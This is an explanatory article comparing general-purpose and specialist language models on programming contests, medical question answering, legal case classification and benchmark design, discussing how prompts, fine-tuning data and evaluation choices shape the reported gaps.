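By July 2026, that limit was gone. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, an OpenAI system competed against 12 of the world's best programmers and won both divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the algorithm division, it solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300.

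An OpenAI researcher described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with "a small harness" for using more computation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system needed about three hours for one problem, after several failed attempts.

### A specialist at the 2026 Olympiad

A month later, a specialist system from the chipmaker NVIDIA scored 535.4 at the IOI, more than any human contestant. The top contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe NVIDIA's run as unofficial and not supervised by the organisers. It followed the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access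 but used up to 760 graphics processors.

The researchers fine-tuned two of NVIDIA's general models, Nemotron-3 Nano and Ultra, on worked solutions to 22,000 contest problems. A stronger general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the solutions. The researchers also trained Nano with reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that earned full marks. The specialised versions have "CC" in their names.

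Ficek and colleagues ran every model themselves, with one program per problem. The table gives the percentage of points for the IOI and the percentage of problems solved for the other two tests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) is a benchmark of olympiad-level problems.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | | |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
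| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |
| **Specialists** | | | |
| Nano-CC | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra-CC | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |

Specialisation improved both models, but GLM-5.2, a stronger general model, beat both specialists on all three tests. This matches the result for o1 and o1-ioi. Training helped the small model far more than the large one. Most of Nano's gain came from training it to imitate the stronger model's solutions, which raised its IOI score from 21.7% to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning then added less than two points.

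For the live contest, the researchers replaced DeepSeek's solutions with GLM-5.2's. This raised Ultra-CC's score on the 2025 problems to 59.4%, still below its teacher's. They then compressed the model to run 3.7 times as fast, to generate more programs in the time available, although this lowered the score to 52.8%.

Those programs went through a procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes 200 programs, and the software submits 10 that differ from one another. The model then receives the best score so far on each subtask and three of the earlier programs, and writes a new batch. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. o1-ioi's software used the contest's feedback only to decide what to submit next, whereas GenCorrect lets the model use it to revise its programs.

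On the 2025 problems, the original Ultra-CC scored 304 points with one program per problem and 502 with GenCorrect. Nano-CC's score rose from 291 to 468 with the same change. Specialist training had added only about 31 points to Ultra's single-program score, so GenCorrect mattered much more than the training.

For the final round of the live contest, the team generated 1,000 programs and ranked them on tests the model had written. This may not have been necessary, since five later runs on the 2026 problems with the standard procedure averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls within that range, and the lowest run would have finished just behind Xu.

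Ficek and colleagues do not report a score for GLM-5.2 with GenCorrect. GLM-5.2 did better than the specialist with a single program, so it might also have done better with the same procedure and hardware. The 2026 result shows that a specialist system can beat the best human contestant, but it does not show whether the system needed a specialist model.

General models have since scored higher on IOI problems. On 29 October 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 100%, GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 95.1%. The two perfect scores cost $5.31 and $6.50 per test. NVIDIA's 535.4 points equal 89.2%, but its system was tested on new problems during the contest, while Vals AI's benchmark uses problems from past contests, which may have been in newer models' training data.

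## Medical question answering: the effect of giving each model its own best prompt

In medical question answering, the prompt can matter more than specialist training, as the software that chose among a model's programs often did in contest programming. Google's leading medical model in 2023 was Med-PaLM 2, a version of the general model PaLM 2 fine-tuned on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple prompt containing five worked examples. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without fine-tuning, using a prompting method called Medprompt.

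### How Medprompt works

Medprompt uses a training set of questions with known answers. For MedQA that is about 10,000 questions.

1. Write the examples. GPT-4 reasons through each training question and picks an answer. The software discards the question if the answer is wrong, because the reasoning is then unreliable.
2. Retrieve. A second network turns every question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test question, the software finds the five closest training questions and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $v\cdot w/(\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert)$.
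3. Shuffle and vote. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the options in a new order each time, and the most frequent answer wins. Shuffling counteracts the model's tendency to favour an option because of its position.

On MedQA, the written reasoning added 3.4 points, and the worked examples and the voting added 2.2 each. Nori and colleagues treat these numbers as approximate, since each gain depends on the order in which they added the parts. Using 20 examples and 11 votes brought the score to 90.6%.

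GPT-4 also received the examples that medical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2. With five fixed examples and no voting, it scored 83.8% when the examples used the experts' reasoning and 86.9% when they used reasoning GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's reasoning was longer and more detailed, and may also have suited the model better. A prompt that works for one model can therefore put another at a disadvantage.

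### Whether this is still general use

Med-PaLM 2 had elaborate prompting too. Many of its answers came from a two-stage procedure that called the model 44 times per question, compared with five for Medprompt. Google also tried several prompting strategies and reported the best result for each dataset, which may have inflated its scores. Nori and colleagues copied those scores and did not run Med-PaLM 2 themselves.

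Changing GPT-4's prompt changed which model scored higher on most of the nine datasets. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 was behind Med-PaLM 2 on seven, tied on one and ahead by 0.1 points on the other. With Medprompt, it was ahead on eight and tied on one. Some of those leads are tiny. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, the lead is one question out of 500. The MedQA lead is about 47 questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

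An elaborate prompt can also overfit the test questions. To check for this, the researchers set aside a random 20% of each dataset until they had finished designing the method. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on these held-out questions and 90.6% on the rest, so overfitting is unlikely. The method also works outside medicine. On eight exams in other fields, including law, accounting and nursing, it raised the average score by 7.3 points over a zero-shot prompt, about the same as the 7.1-point gain on the medical tests.

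But all these tests were multiple-choice, and a patient who types a question into a chatbot has no list of options to shuffle and no collection of similar questions with known answers. The follow-up paper *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes Medprompt as a way to steer general models towards specialised domains "at run-time". GPT-4 with Medprompt is better described as a general model inside a specialist system. A developer could get that system's score without fine-tuning GPT-4, while an ordinary user would have got something closer to the 81.4%.

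### Matched base models

The 2023 comparison can't show what medical training contributed. Let $M$ be the score of a medical model, $B$ the score of the base model it came from, and $G$ the score of a rival general model. Then

$$M-G=(M-B)+(B-G)$$

Only $M-B$ measures the effect of medical training. The rest of $M-G$ is the difference between the two companies' base models, including their size and original training data. For Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 with Medprompt, $M-G$ is −3.7 points on MedQA. With that gap, medical training might have added ten points to a much weaker base model, or nothing to one almost as good as GPT-4.

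In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured $M-B$ directly by comparing seven medical language models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion weights, with their base models. Developers had made most of the medical models by further pre-training the base model on research articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The tests were 13 sets of exam-style questions, nine of them on single subjects such as anatomy.

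The researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. They combined 11 layouts with 10 sets of three worked examples, tried all 110 combinations on validation questions, and used the best one for the test. Where a medical model's developers had specified a layout, the researchers kept it and varied only the examples.

They also used a method called the bootstrap to test whether each difference could be due to chance. A program draws questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It subtracts the other model's score on that set from the medical model's score, and repeats the process 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences are all above zero, the medical model wins. If they are all below zero, it loses, and otherwise the result is a tie.

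Suppose that on a 100-question test, the medical model is right and the base model wrong on 12 questions, and the reverse is true for 8. The medical model leads by 4 points, but the interval for that lead runs from about −5 to +13 points, so the result counts as a tie. A tie doesn't prove that the two models are equally good, especially on the single-subject tests, which had only 100 to 310 questions each.

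### Wins, ties and losses

With three worked examples, the seven medical models on average won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of datasets. Clinical-Camel has only 11 datasets because its developers had trained it on part of MedQA, which counts as two datasets.

| Medical model | Base model | Own prompts: wins / ties / losses | Medical model's prompt for both |
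|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4 / 9 / 0 | 5 / 8 / 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 / 9 / 4 | 0 / 13 / 0 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 / 7 / 4 | 6 / 5 / 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 1 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 9 / 0 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 / 3 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 5 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 6 / 7 / 0 | 0 / 13 / 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 / 1 / 12 | 1 / 6 / 6 |
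| **Total** | | **11 / 44 / 34** | **21 / 57 / 11** |

Two small models, Meditron-7B and BioMedGPT-LM, account for 22 of the 34 losses with separate prompts. Many losses probably came from answers in the wrong format. In the main test, the models wrote free text with greedy decoding, and an ambiguous reply counted as wrong. When Jeong and colleagues limited answers to the option letters and took the most probable one, losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while wins stayed almost the same at 11.2%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that medical training rarely helped than that it did harm.

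### A prompt chosen for one side

When both models used the medical model's prompt, the medical model's wins nearly doubled, from 11 to 21, and its losses fell by two thirds. Many papers also count any lead as a win, however small. In the zero-shot tests, the medical models' average win rate was 9.4% with separate prompts and significance testing, but 70.5% when both models used the medical model's prompt and every lead counted as a win.

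For Clinical-Camel, a small difference between prompts was enough to change the result. It won on no dataset and lost on four when each model had its own prompt, but won on six and lost on none when both models used Clinical-Camel's prompt. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, shows the two layouts for one dataset. The instruction is identical, but Clinical-Camel's layout puts the word "Question" between asterisks and follows it with an equals sign, while the base model's puts hash signs before the word and a colon after it. The worked examples could also differ.

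BioMistral was the only medical model to beat its base model in both the zero-shot and three-shot tests, but its six three-shot wins all became ties when the base model was given BioMistral's prompt. The base model must have done better with that prompt than with the one the search had picked for it. For some subjects, the validation sets used in the search had only 11 to 33 questions. Trying 110 prompts on 11 questions will often select one that scored well by chance. A fairer test might give each model the better of the two prompts, judged on a larger validation set.

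BioMistral's lead also doesn't carry over to every kind of question. In *DocTalk* (2026), which tests open-ended clinical questions, BioMistral did poorly on every metric, while the Mistral model it was built on did reasonably well.

### Clinical notes and further training

One objection to these results is that they measure performance on exams. Hospitals might instead use a model to read patients' notes or interpret scans, and medical training could help more with those tasks.

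The extended study tested ten medical models on eight datasets of clinical notes. The tasks included answering questions about hospital discharge summaries, expanding abbreviations and checking whether a note mentions asthma. With zero-shot prompts, the medical models won 28.0% of comparisons and lost 36.0%. With three examples in the prompt, they won 26.7% and lost 56.7%, though only three of the datasets had notes short enough for that test.

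Most of the large zero-shot gains came from two models based on Llama 2 70B, which had no instruction tuning. Clinical-Camel beat Llama 2 70B on seven of the eight datasets zero-shot, but on none of the three where both models had worked examples. Its training had included conversations, so it may have learned how to respond to a request rather than how to read a clinical note. The other model, Med42-v1-70B, still beat Llama 2 70B on two of the three datasets with worked examples.

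Jeong and colleagues point out that clinical notes have their own jargon and frequent grammatical errors, which makes them very different from research articles. The results are therefore evidence against training a model on articles to prepare it for reading notes. A model trained on notes might do better.

Medical training helped more when the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each dataset. On exam questions, the medical models won 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. A hospital with labelled examples of its own task would probably have gained little by starting from one of these medical models.

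### MedGemma and its base

Google's MedGemma models, released in 2025, are medical versions of its general model Gemma 3. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) compares them with base models of the same size. The table gives F1 scores for chest X-rays and accuracy for the other tests.

| Test | Size, in billions of weights | MedGemma | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | | | |
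| MedQA | 27 | 87.7 | 74.9 | 92.6 |
| MedXpertQA, harder exam questions | 27 | 25.7 | 15.7 | 43.1 |
| Simulated consultations | 27 | 46.0 | 35.2 | 48.4 |
| Questions about synthetic patient records | 27 | 86.3 | 84.2 | 95.4 |
| MMLU Pro, general knowledge | 27 | 60.2 | 67.5 | |
| **Images** | | | | |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 4 | 48.1 | 32.6 | 37.0 |
| Tissue samples | 4 | 69.8 | 37.1 | 42.7 |
| Retina photographs | 4 | 64.9 | 14.4 | 27.7 |
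| Skin conditions | 4 | 71.8 | 52.5 | 81.0 |

MedGemma's gains on exams are much larger than those in Jeong and colleagues' study, partly because its training included MedQA's training questions and over 180,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its training included nothing from MedXpertQA, where the 27-billion-parameter model still gained 10 points and the 4-billion-parameter model gained 2.6. The larger model's MedQA score may also have benefited from extra computation, since it is labeled "with test-time scaling" in the report and Gemma's score is not.

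MedXpertQA also shows why the choice of comparison model matters. OpenAI's o3, a general model, scored 54.6%, which is 28.9 points above MedGemma. Medical training added 10 points to the score of MedGemma's base model, but that model was 38.9 points behind o3.

The best evidence here that medical training helps with work like a doctor's comes from the simulated consultations, in which the model questions a patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. MedGemma scored 10.8 points higher than its base model on 200 cases based on hospital records that were not in its training data. On questions about patient records, it scored only 2.1 points higher than the base model. Google then trained it further on similar questions, which raised its score to 93.6%, above o3's 92.5% and close to Gemini's 95.4%.

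MedGemma's largest advantage is on images. Its developers trained its image encoder on over 33 million medical images with text, mostly small patches of tissue samples. On tissue and retina images, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma beat both its base model, Gemma, and the much larger Gemini. Those test images came from the same collections as the training data, which helps a specialist model learn the grading conventions as well as the medicine. On the retina test, which asks for one of five grades of eye disease, Gemma scored below the 20% expected from guessing. But MedGemma also led by 15 points on the CheXpert X-rays, a collection it had not seen in training.

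Unlike Jeong and colleagues, Google did not search for a separate prompt for each model. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) states that Google optimised prompts by hand for MedGemma, as it had for earlier versions, and that changing a prompt sometimes had a large effect. For the general models in the 2025 tests, Google added a line such as "You are a helpful medical assistant", because it could improve their scores. The comparison may therefore favour MedGemma, though a better prompt for Gemma would be unlikely to close gaps of 30 points or more.

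### Newer general models and HealthBench

General models have since narrowed the gap on some images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.4% on the retina test, up from 27.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier. MedGemma 1.5, a specialist model with 4 billion weights, scored 76.8%. MedGemma's lead over Google's top general model shrank from 37 points to 13, although Google also changed some prompts between the two reports.

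MedGemma 1.5 has a much larger lead in writing diagnoses from whole slides of tissue, with a ROUGE score of 49.4 against 12.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. ROUGE compares each diagnosis with the original pathologist's report. Google also used ROUGE as a reward when training MedGemma 1.5 on this task, so the gap probably exaggerates the model's advantage in pathology.

On text, the general model is well ahead. Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.2% on MedXpertQA, and the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 21.8% in the same report. On 962 questions about real discharge summaries, Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0%, that MedGemma model 90.7%, and its Gemma base 90.3%. The small gap between MedGemma and its base fits the 2024 finding that medical training adds little to reading clinical notes.

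Other studies from 2026 disagree about how much current medical models gain over general ones. *Medmarks* (2026), which leaves out medical models it considers severely outdated, found that the newer ones beat their general counterparts on most datasets. The exception was Baichuan-M3, which scored slightly below Qwen3 235B on questions with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603). It scored higher on open-ended tasks (0.568 against 0.516), an advantage that would not have shown up in a test using only questions with checkable answers.

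*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on its own benchmark, MR-Bench. Several medical models that had improved on exams, including the 4-billion-weight MedGemma, did worse than their base models. Among open models with under 10 billion weights, the general model Qwen3-8B had the highest average, 43.6%. Leading general models, in a group that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached only about 60%.

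The choice of base model could explain some of this disagreement. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes fine-tuning six general models on the same medical data. Average exam scores rose by 5.3 points for Apertus-70B and 4.9 for OLMo-2-32B, but the changes for Gemma 3 27B and two EuroLLM models were too small to distinguish from chance.

All six improved on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, where an LLM judge checks each reply against a list of criteria. Apertus-70B rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, while the comparison model, MedGemma 27B, scored 54.8%. The judge was Gemma 4 31B, a newer model from the same family as MedGemma, so it may have favoured MedGemma's style. The judge has no such link to Apertus, so Apertus-70B's 10-point gain is more convincing than MedGemma's lead.

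The same training lowered the average score on general tests for four of the six models. Most of the drop came from IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Those four models lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on it. A medical model with this weakness could do well with the prompt its developers recommend but badly with a user's own wording.

*Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) compares general and medical models as groups, without pairing each medical model with its base. The general models did better on average in decision support, summarising and diagnosis, though a medical model, ClinicalGPT-R1, had the top score in diagnosis. The survey recommends using medical models for diagnostic questions and general ones for most other work. That advice suits a hospital choosing among existing models, but the group averages can't show whether medical training caused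 the differences.

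## Legal and social-science classification: where labelled examples favour specialists

Most of the medical models had been trained on research articles, which rarely gave them an advantage. Small models fine-tuned instead on labelled examples of the exact task have had some of their largest leads over general models in text classification, where a system assigns each document to a category.

To study how courts behave, legal scholars need thousands of opinions labelled with facts such as the legal issue and the outcome. Research assistants manage a few dozen labels an hour, so scholars have begun to prompt models such as GPT-4 instead. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether prompting is the best option and found that a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights was far more accurate.

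### How the researchers built the tasks

The labels come from two databases that political scientists use to study judges. One covers US Supreme Court decisions since 1946, and the other covers decisions of the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. Annotators filled in both by following a codebook, a manual that defines each variable and its possible values. The researchers turned the databases into a test in four steps:

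1. They made each variable into a multiple-choice question, keeping close to the codebook's wording. This produced 260 tasks, 38 of them about the Supreme Court. (The paper counts 232 appeals tasks, but the total and the published averages fit 222.)
2. They matched 24,916 cases with the text of the court's majority opinion.
3. They used 70% of the cases for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.
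4. In each task, they removed cases with the most common answer until it made up no more than half of the total, so that a model could not score well by always choosing it.

The resulting dataset had about 719,000 questions with answers, roughly half a million of them for training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on all 260 tasks at once to produce Lawma 8B. The table gives average accuracy, counting every task equally. The general models had no worked examples and answered with a single letter.

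| System | All tasks (%) | Supreme Court (%) | Courts of appeals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 41.7 | 31.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.6 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.4 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 63.4 |
| Lawma 8B | 80.2 | 82.4 | 79.9 |

Lawma, a fine-tuned Llama model, beat GPT-4 on about 95% of the legal classification tasks tested. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model did barely better than a program that gives the same answer every time.

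Removing the common answers probably widened the gap. With those answers included and every question weighted equally, GPT-4 scored 77% and Lawma 88%. That 11-point difference is closer to what a scholar would see when labelling a whole database, while the 17-point difference matters more to someone looking for rarer outcomes.

### Newer general models on the same benchmark

The version of the study published a year later, *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025), names the benchmark CaselawQA and tests newer models on it, this time prompting the general models to think step by step before answering.

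| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| **General models** | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 74 |
| GPT-4.5 | 76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 |
| **Specialists** | |
| Lawma 135M | 77 |
| Lawma 1B | 85 |
| Lawma 8B | 87 |

The specialist's lead over the best general model had fallen from 17 points to 9. Part of that change may come from the scoring, since the newer average counts each question equally, rather than each task. Even so, a specialist with only 135 million weights, small enough to run on a laptop, nearly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

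All of these general models date from early 2025 or before, and the flagships of late 2026 are much stronger. Their LegalBench scores can't show whether they have caught up with Lawma, because LegalBench has different questions, many of them about contracts and privacy policies, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not run Lawma on it. Vals AI's *LegalBench* page listed Claude Fable 5 first in October 2026 with 88.56%, and the next two models were within 0.3 points. A new run on CaselawQA would also need care, because both court databases are public and a recent model may have been trained on some of the labels.

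The size of the gap varies a lot by task. Lawma 8B beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on seven of ten variables of particular interest to legal scholars and matched it on the other three. It led by 20 points on identifying where an appeals case had begun, and by 30 points on the harder task of judging, from the Supreme Court's opinion alone, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. Claude did no better on that harder task than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

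### What the labels teach

One Supreme Court variable records whether a decision altered a precedent. Under the prompt's instructions, the answer is yes if the opinion "effectively says" that it overruled one of the Court's own earlier decisions. Calling a precedent "disapproved" or "no longer good law" also counts, but distinguishing a precedent (explaining why it doesn't apply to the present case) does not.

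Suppose a court confines an old ruling "to its facts" and remarks that later cases have left little of it in force. The word "effectively" in the instruction suggests the answer is yes, since no lawyer could rely on the ruling again. But the opinion uses none of the listed phrases, and confining a case to its facts resembles distinguishing it. Careful lawyers could disagree, and the instruction doesn't settle the question. The database needs a single answer, so its annotators had to adopt a convention, which a dozen labelled opinions of this kind would show a model.

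Conventions like this limit the score of even a model that understands every opinion. If 80 of 100 opinions are clear and 20 are borderline, a model that understands all 100 but decides the borderline ones differently from the annotators scores 80%. A weaker model that has learned the convention could beat it. Part of a specialist's lead may therefore reflect knowledge of the annotators' habits, including their consistent mistakes, rather than a better understanding of law. Matching those habits is the goal for a scholar who wants to extend an existing database, but it is much less useful to one who has a new question and no annotators yet.

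An experiment with the two databases gives some idea of how much of the gain from fine-tuning depends on having labels for the target tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the appeals tasks alone and tested it on the Supreme Court tasks. Its accuracy rose by up to 18.8 points, from 32.8% to 51.6%, presumably because it had learned to handle long opinions and this style of question. Lawma, which had also trained on Supreme Court labels, reached 82.4%, so training on appeals cases alone produced at most 38% of Lawma's gain. With further training on appeals cases, the improvement shrank to 11.3 points.

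Further training on legal text does not replace training on labelled examples. SaulLM 54B, a version of the general model Mixtral further trained on legal documents and instructions, scored 47% on CaselawQA. That was 4 points above Mixtral but 12 points below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

### Comparing Lawma with human agreement

For some appeals variables, the database reports how often two annotators independently gave the same answer. The table compares this agreement rate with Lawma's accuracy, which the researchers adjusted to correct for the removal of common answers.

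| Variable | Two annotators agree (%) | Lawma 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit (which appeals court) | 100 | 93.2 |
| General issue | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Treatment of the lower court's decision | 95.2 | 91.1 |
| Liberal or conservative direction | 94.0 | 80.5 |
| Where the case began | 83.2 | 80.1 |

A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree, as Lawma's did on one variable (78.7% against 76%), although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call that rate a natural upper bound. If two annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 87% of the time and err independently, they agree in 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77% of cases, when both are right or both are wrong. A model that always gave the true answer would match either annotator 87% of the time.

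A stronger model has the most room to improve on the direction variable. Annotators agreed on it 94% of the time, so trained people can apply the codebook with little doubt, but Lawma was wrong in almost one case in five.

### How many labels a specialist needs

Most scholars could not afford anywhere near half a million training examples, so the researchers also fine-tuned Llama on one task at a time with between 10 and 1,000 examples, repeating each run with five random selections. Llama matched or beat GPT-4 on six of the ten highlighted variables with 50 examples, on eight with 250 and on all ten with 1,000. With several hundred examples, it matched or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on seven. The Claude comparison is rough because the researchers, to save money, gave Claude only 100 questions per task, which leaves a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

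At 30 labels an hour, 250 labels take a little over eight hours. The full labelling time is somewhat longer, because the researchers used a separate set of labelled cases to decide when to stop training. Using a general model also requires some labelling. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, argue that researchers have to check a model against their own task whatever its benchmark scores, and they recommend starting with small, open models. Researchers can begin a training set with the labels from that check, provided they keep some aside for the final test.

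Labels for related questions help too. On seven of the ten variables, a model trained once through all 260 tasks beat one trained on that variable alone. Work in other fields also suggests that a specialist needs only part of a large dataset. In *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a model that was first trained on several related datasets needed only 20% of the data to come within 0.005 F1 of full fine-tuning at extracting facts from patients' notes.

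### Giving the general model more help

In Lawma's main comparison, the fine-tuned model was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, while the general model was given none. This comparison is useful to a scholar choosing between two ready-made methods, but it doesn't show how well a general model would do with some of those examples.

Adding worked examples to the prompt helped little. GPT-4 scored 62.9% without examples and 58.4% with three, but the three-example test used a version of the model that accepts longer prompts, so the examples may not have caused the drop. In the researchers' 2025 tests with 15 examples, the smallest Llama models improved, but Llama 3.3 70B did not.

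The length of court opinions limits how many examples fit in a prompt. Fifteen opinions, at up to 8,000 tokens each, can nearly fill Llama's limit of 128,000 tokens. Three examples also can't show every possible answer in the 28% of tasks that have more than ten options. A better test might use Medprompt's retrieval step to fill the prompt with the training cases most similar to each new opinion. The general model would then draw on the same labels as the specialist.

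Reasoning before the answer raised Llama 3 70B's score only slightly, from 62.3% to 64.0% with every question counting equally, and took about a hundred times as much computation. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which are built to reason at length, also stayed well below Lawma. This would fit with many errors coming from unknown conventions, since a model can't deduce a convention that the prompt doesn't contain.

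Adding the codebook should help more, and the Lawma prompts already contained a short form of it. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) tested longer descriptions on the task of classifying legal reasoning. It measured performance with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories and so counts rare ones as much as common ones. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4 scored 0.22 on the harder version of the task, while the fine-tuned specialist scored 0.70. On a simpler version, GPT-4 scored 0.46 and the specialist scored 0.82.

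Researchers can also improve the instructions. *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data in Tasks Requiring Highly Specialized Domain Expertise?* (2023) gave GPT-4 an almost exact copy of the guidelines that human annotators had used on court opinions, then looked for shortcomings in the guidelines and revised them. Revising the guidelines is another way to pass on a convention, but someone has to notice the convention first and put it into words.

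*Lawma* did not tune the prompts for the general models, because doing so for 260 tasks would have taken too much time and legal knowledge. It acknowledges that wording can matter a great deal in legal tasks, so the general models' scores are probably somewhat low. Stoltz and colleagues describe how weak baselines have misled other fields. One team re-examined seven papers that reported gains from reinforcement learning and found no improvement, because the papers had understated the models' scores before training. Better prompts could shrink a 9-point lead, but they would less easily explain a 30-point lead on a single variable.

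### Similar results outside law

Bucher and Martini (2024) found the same pattern in the social sciences, in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models in Text Classification*. They compared ChatGPT and Claude Opus, prompted without examples, with much smaller models fine-tuned for each task. The tasks included recognising sentiment, emotions and party positions in news, tweets and speeches. The fine-tuned models did better in every comparison. However, the general models are now several generations old, and again only the fine-tuned models had labelled examples.

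*LLMs that Understand Processes* (Pyrih, Rebmann and van der Aa, 2025) studies an option between the two extremes, training a model on related tasks but not on the one used to test it. The tasks come from process mining, the analysis of the steps in a business process. One is to recognise that approving an application before reviewing it makes no sense. Others are to predict the next step or draw a diagram of the whole process.

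The researchers divided five such tasks into three groups: spotting anomalies, predicting steps and drawing processes. They trained general models on two groups, with several phrasings of each instruction, and tested them on the third. This considerably improved prediction and drawing, but the results for anomalies varied from model to model. On one task, a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.562 out of 1, while an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on that task scored 0.88. The larger model had no examples of the task, and the collection contains between 15,580 and 575,339 for each task, so the gap mostly reflects the benefit of training on examples of the task.

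### The same task training for every model

General models can also gain an advantage from training that outsiders cannot see. Developers increasingly include exam-style questions in pre-training, or choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination because the model is trained on the type of question, not the actual test questions. The researchers regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but one model can look more capable than another only because it has had more of this training.

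They tested 56 models that developers had released after pre-training alone, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The two tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. They fitted each model's accuracy $A$ to this formula:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

$C$ is the computation used in pre-training, estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Below the threshold $c_e$, a model's accuracy is $r$, the level expected from guessing, and above it accuracy rises at the rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The main quantity is $\theta$, the newer models' lead at equal computation.

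Next, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, and fitted the formula again. To check the method, they created an artificial gap by training copies of some older models on practice material, then gave the copies and the originals the same further training.

| Comparison | MMLU lead before, in points | After | GSM8K lead before, in points | After |
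|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

After all the models received the same training, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. Models with more pre-training computation still scored higher, so the training had not simply brought every model to the same maximum score. Differences between developers also shrank. Before the training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had clearly beaten Meta's Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models had scored at chance level. Afterwards, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of pre-training computation.

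Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from skill with the multiple-choice format. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they were 0.1 points ahead when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3. They were 12 points ahead when the prompt listed the options and asked for a letter. The questions were the same, so memorised answers can't easily explain the difference.

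The drawback of this method is that fine-tuning turns a general model into a specialist, so the comparison measures which model is the better starting point for a specialist. Only people with labelled data can act on the result.
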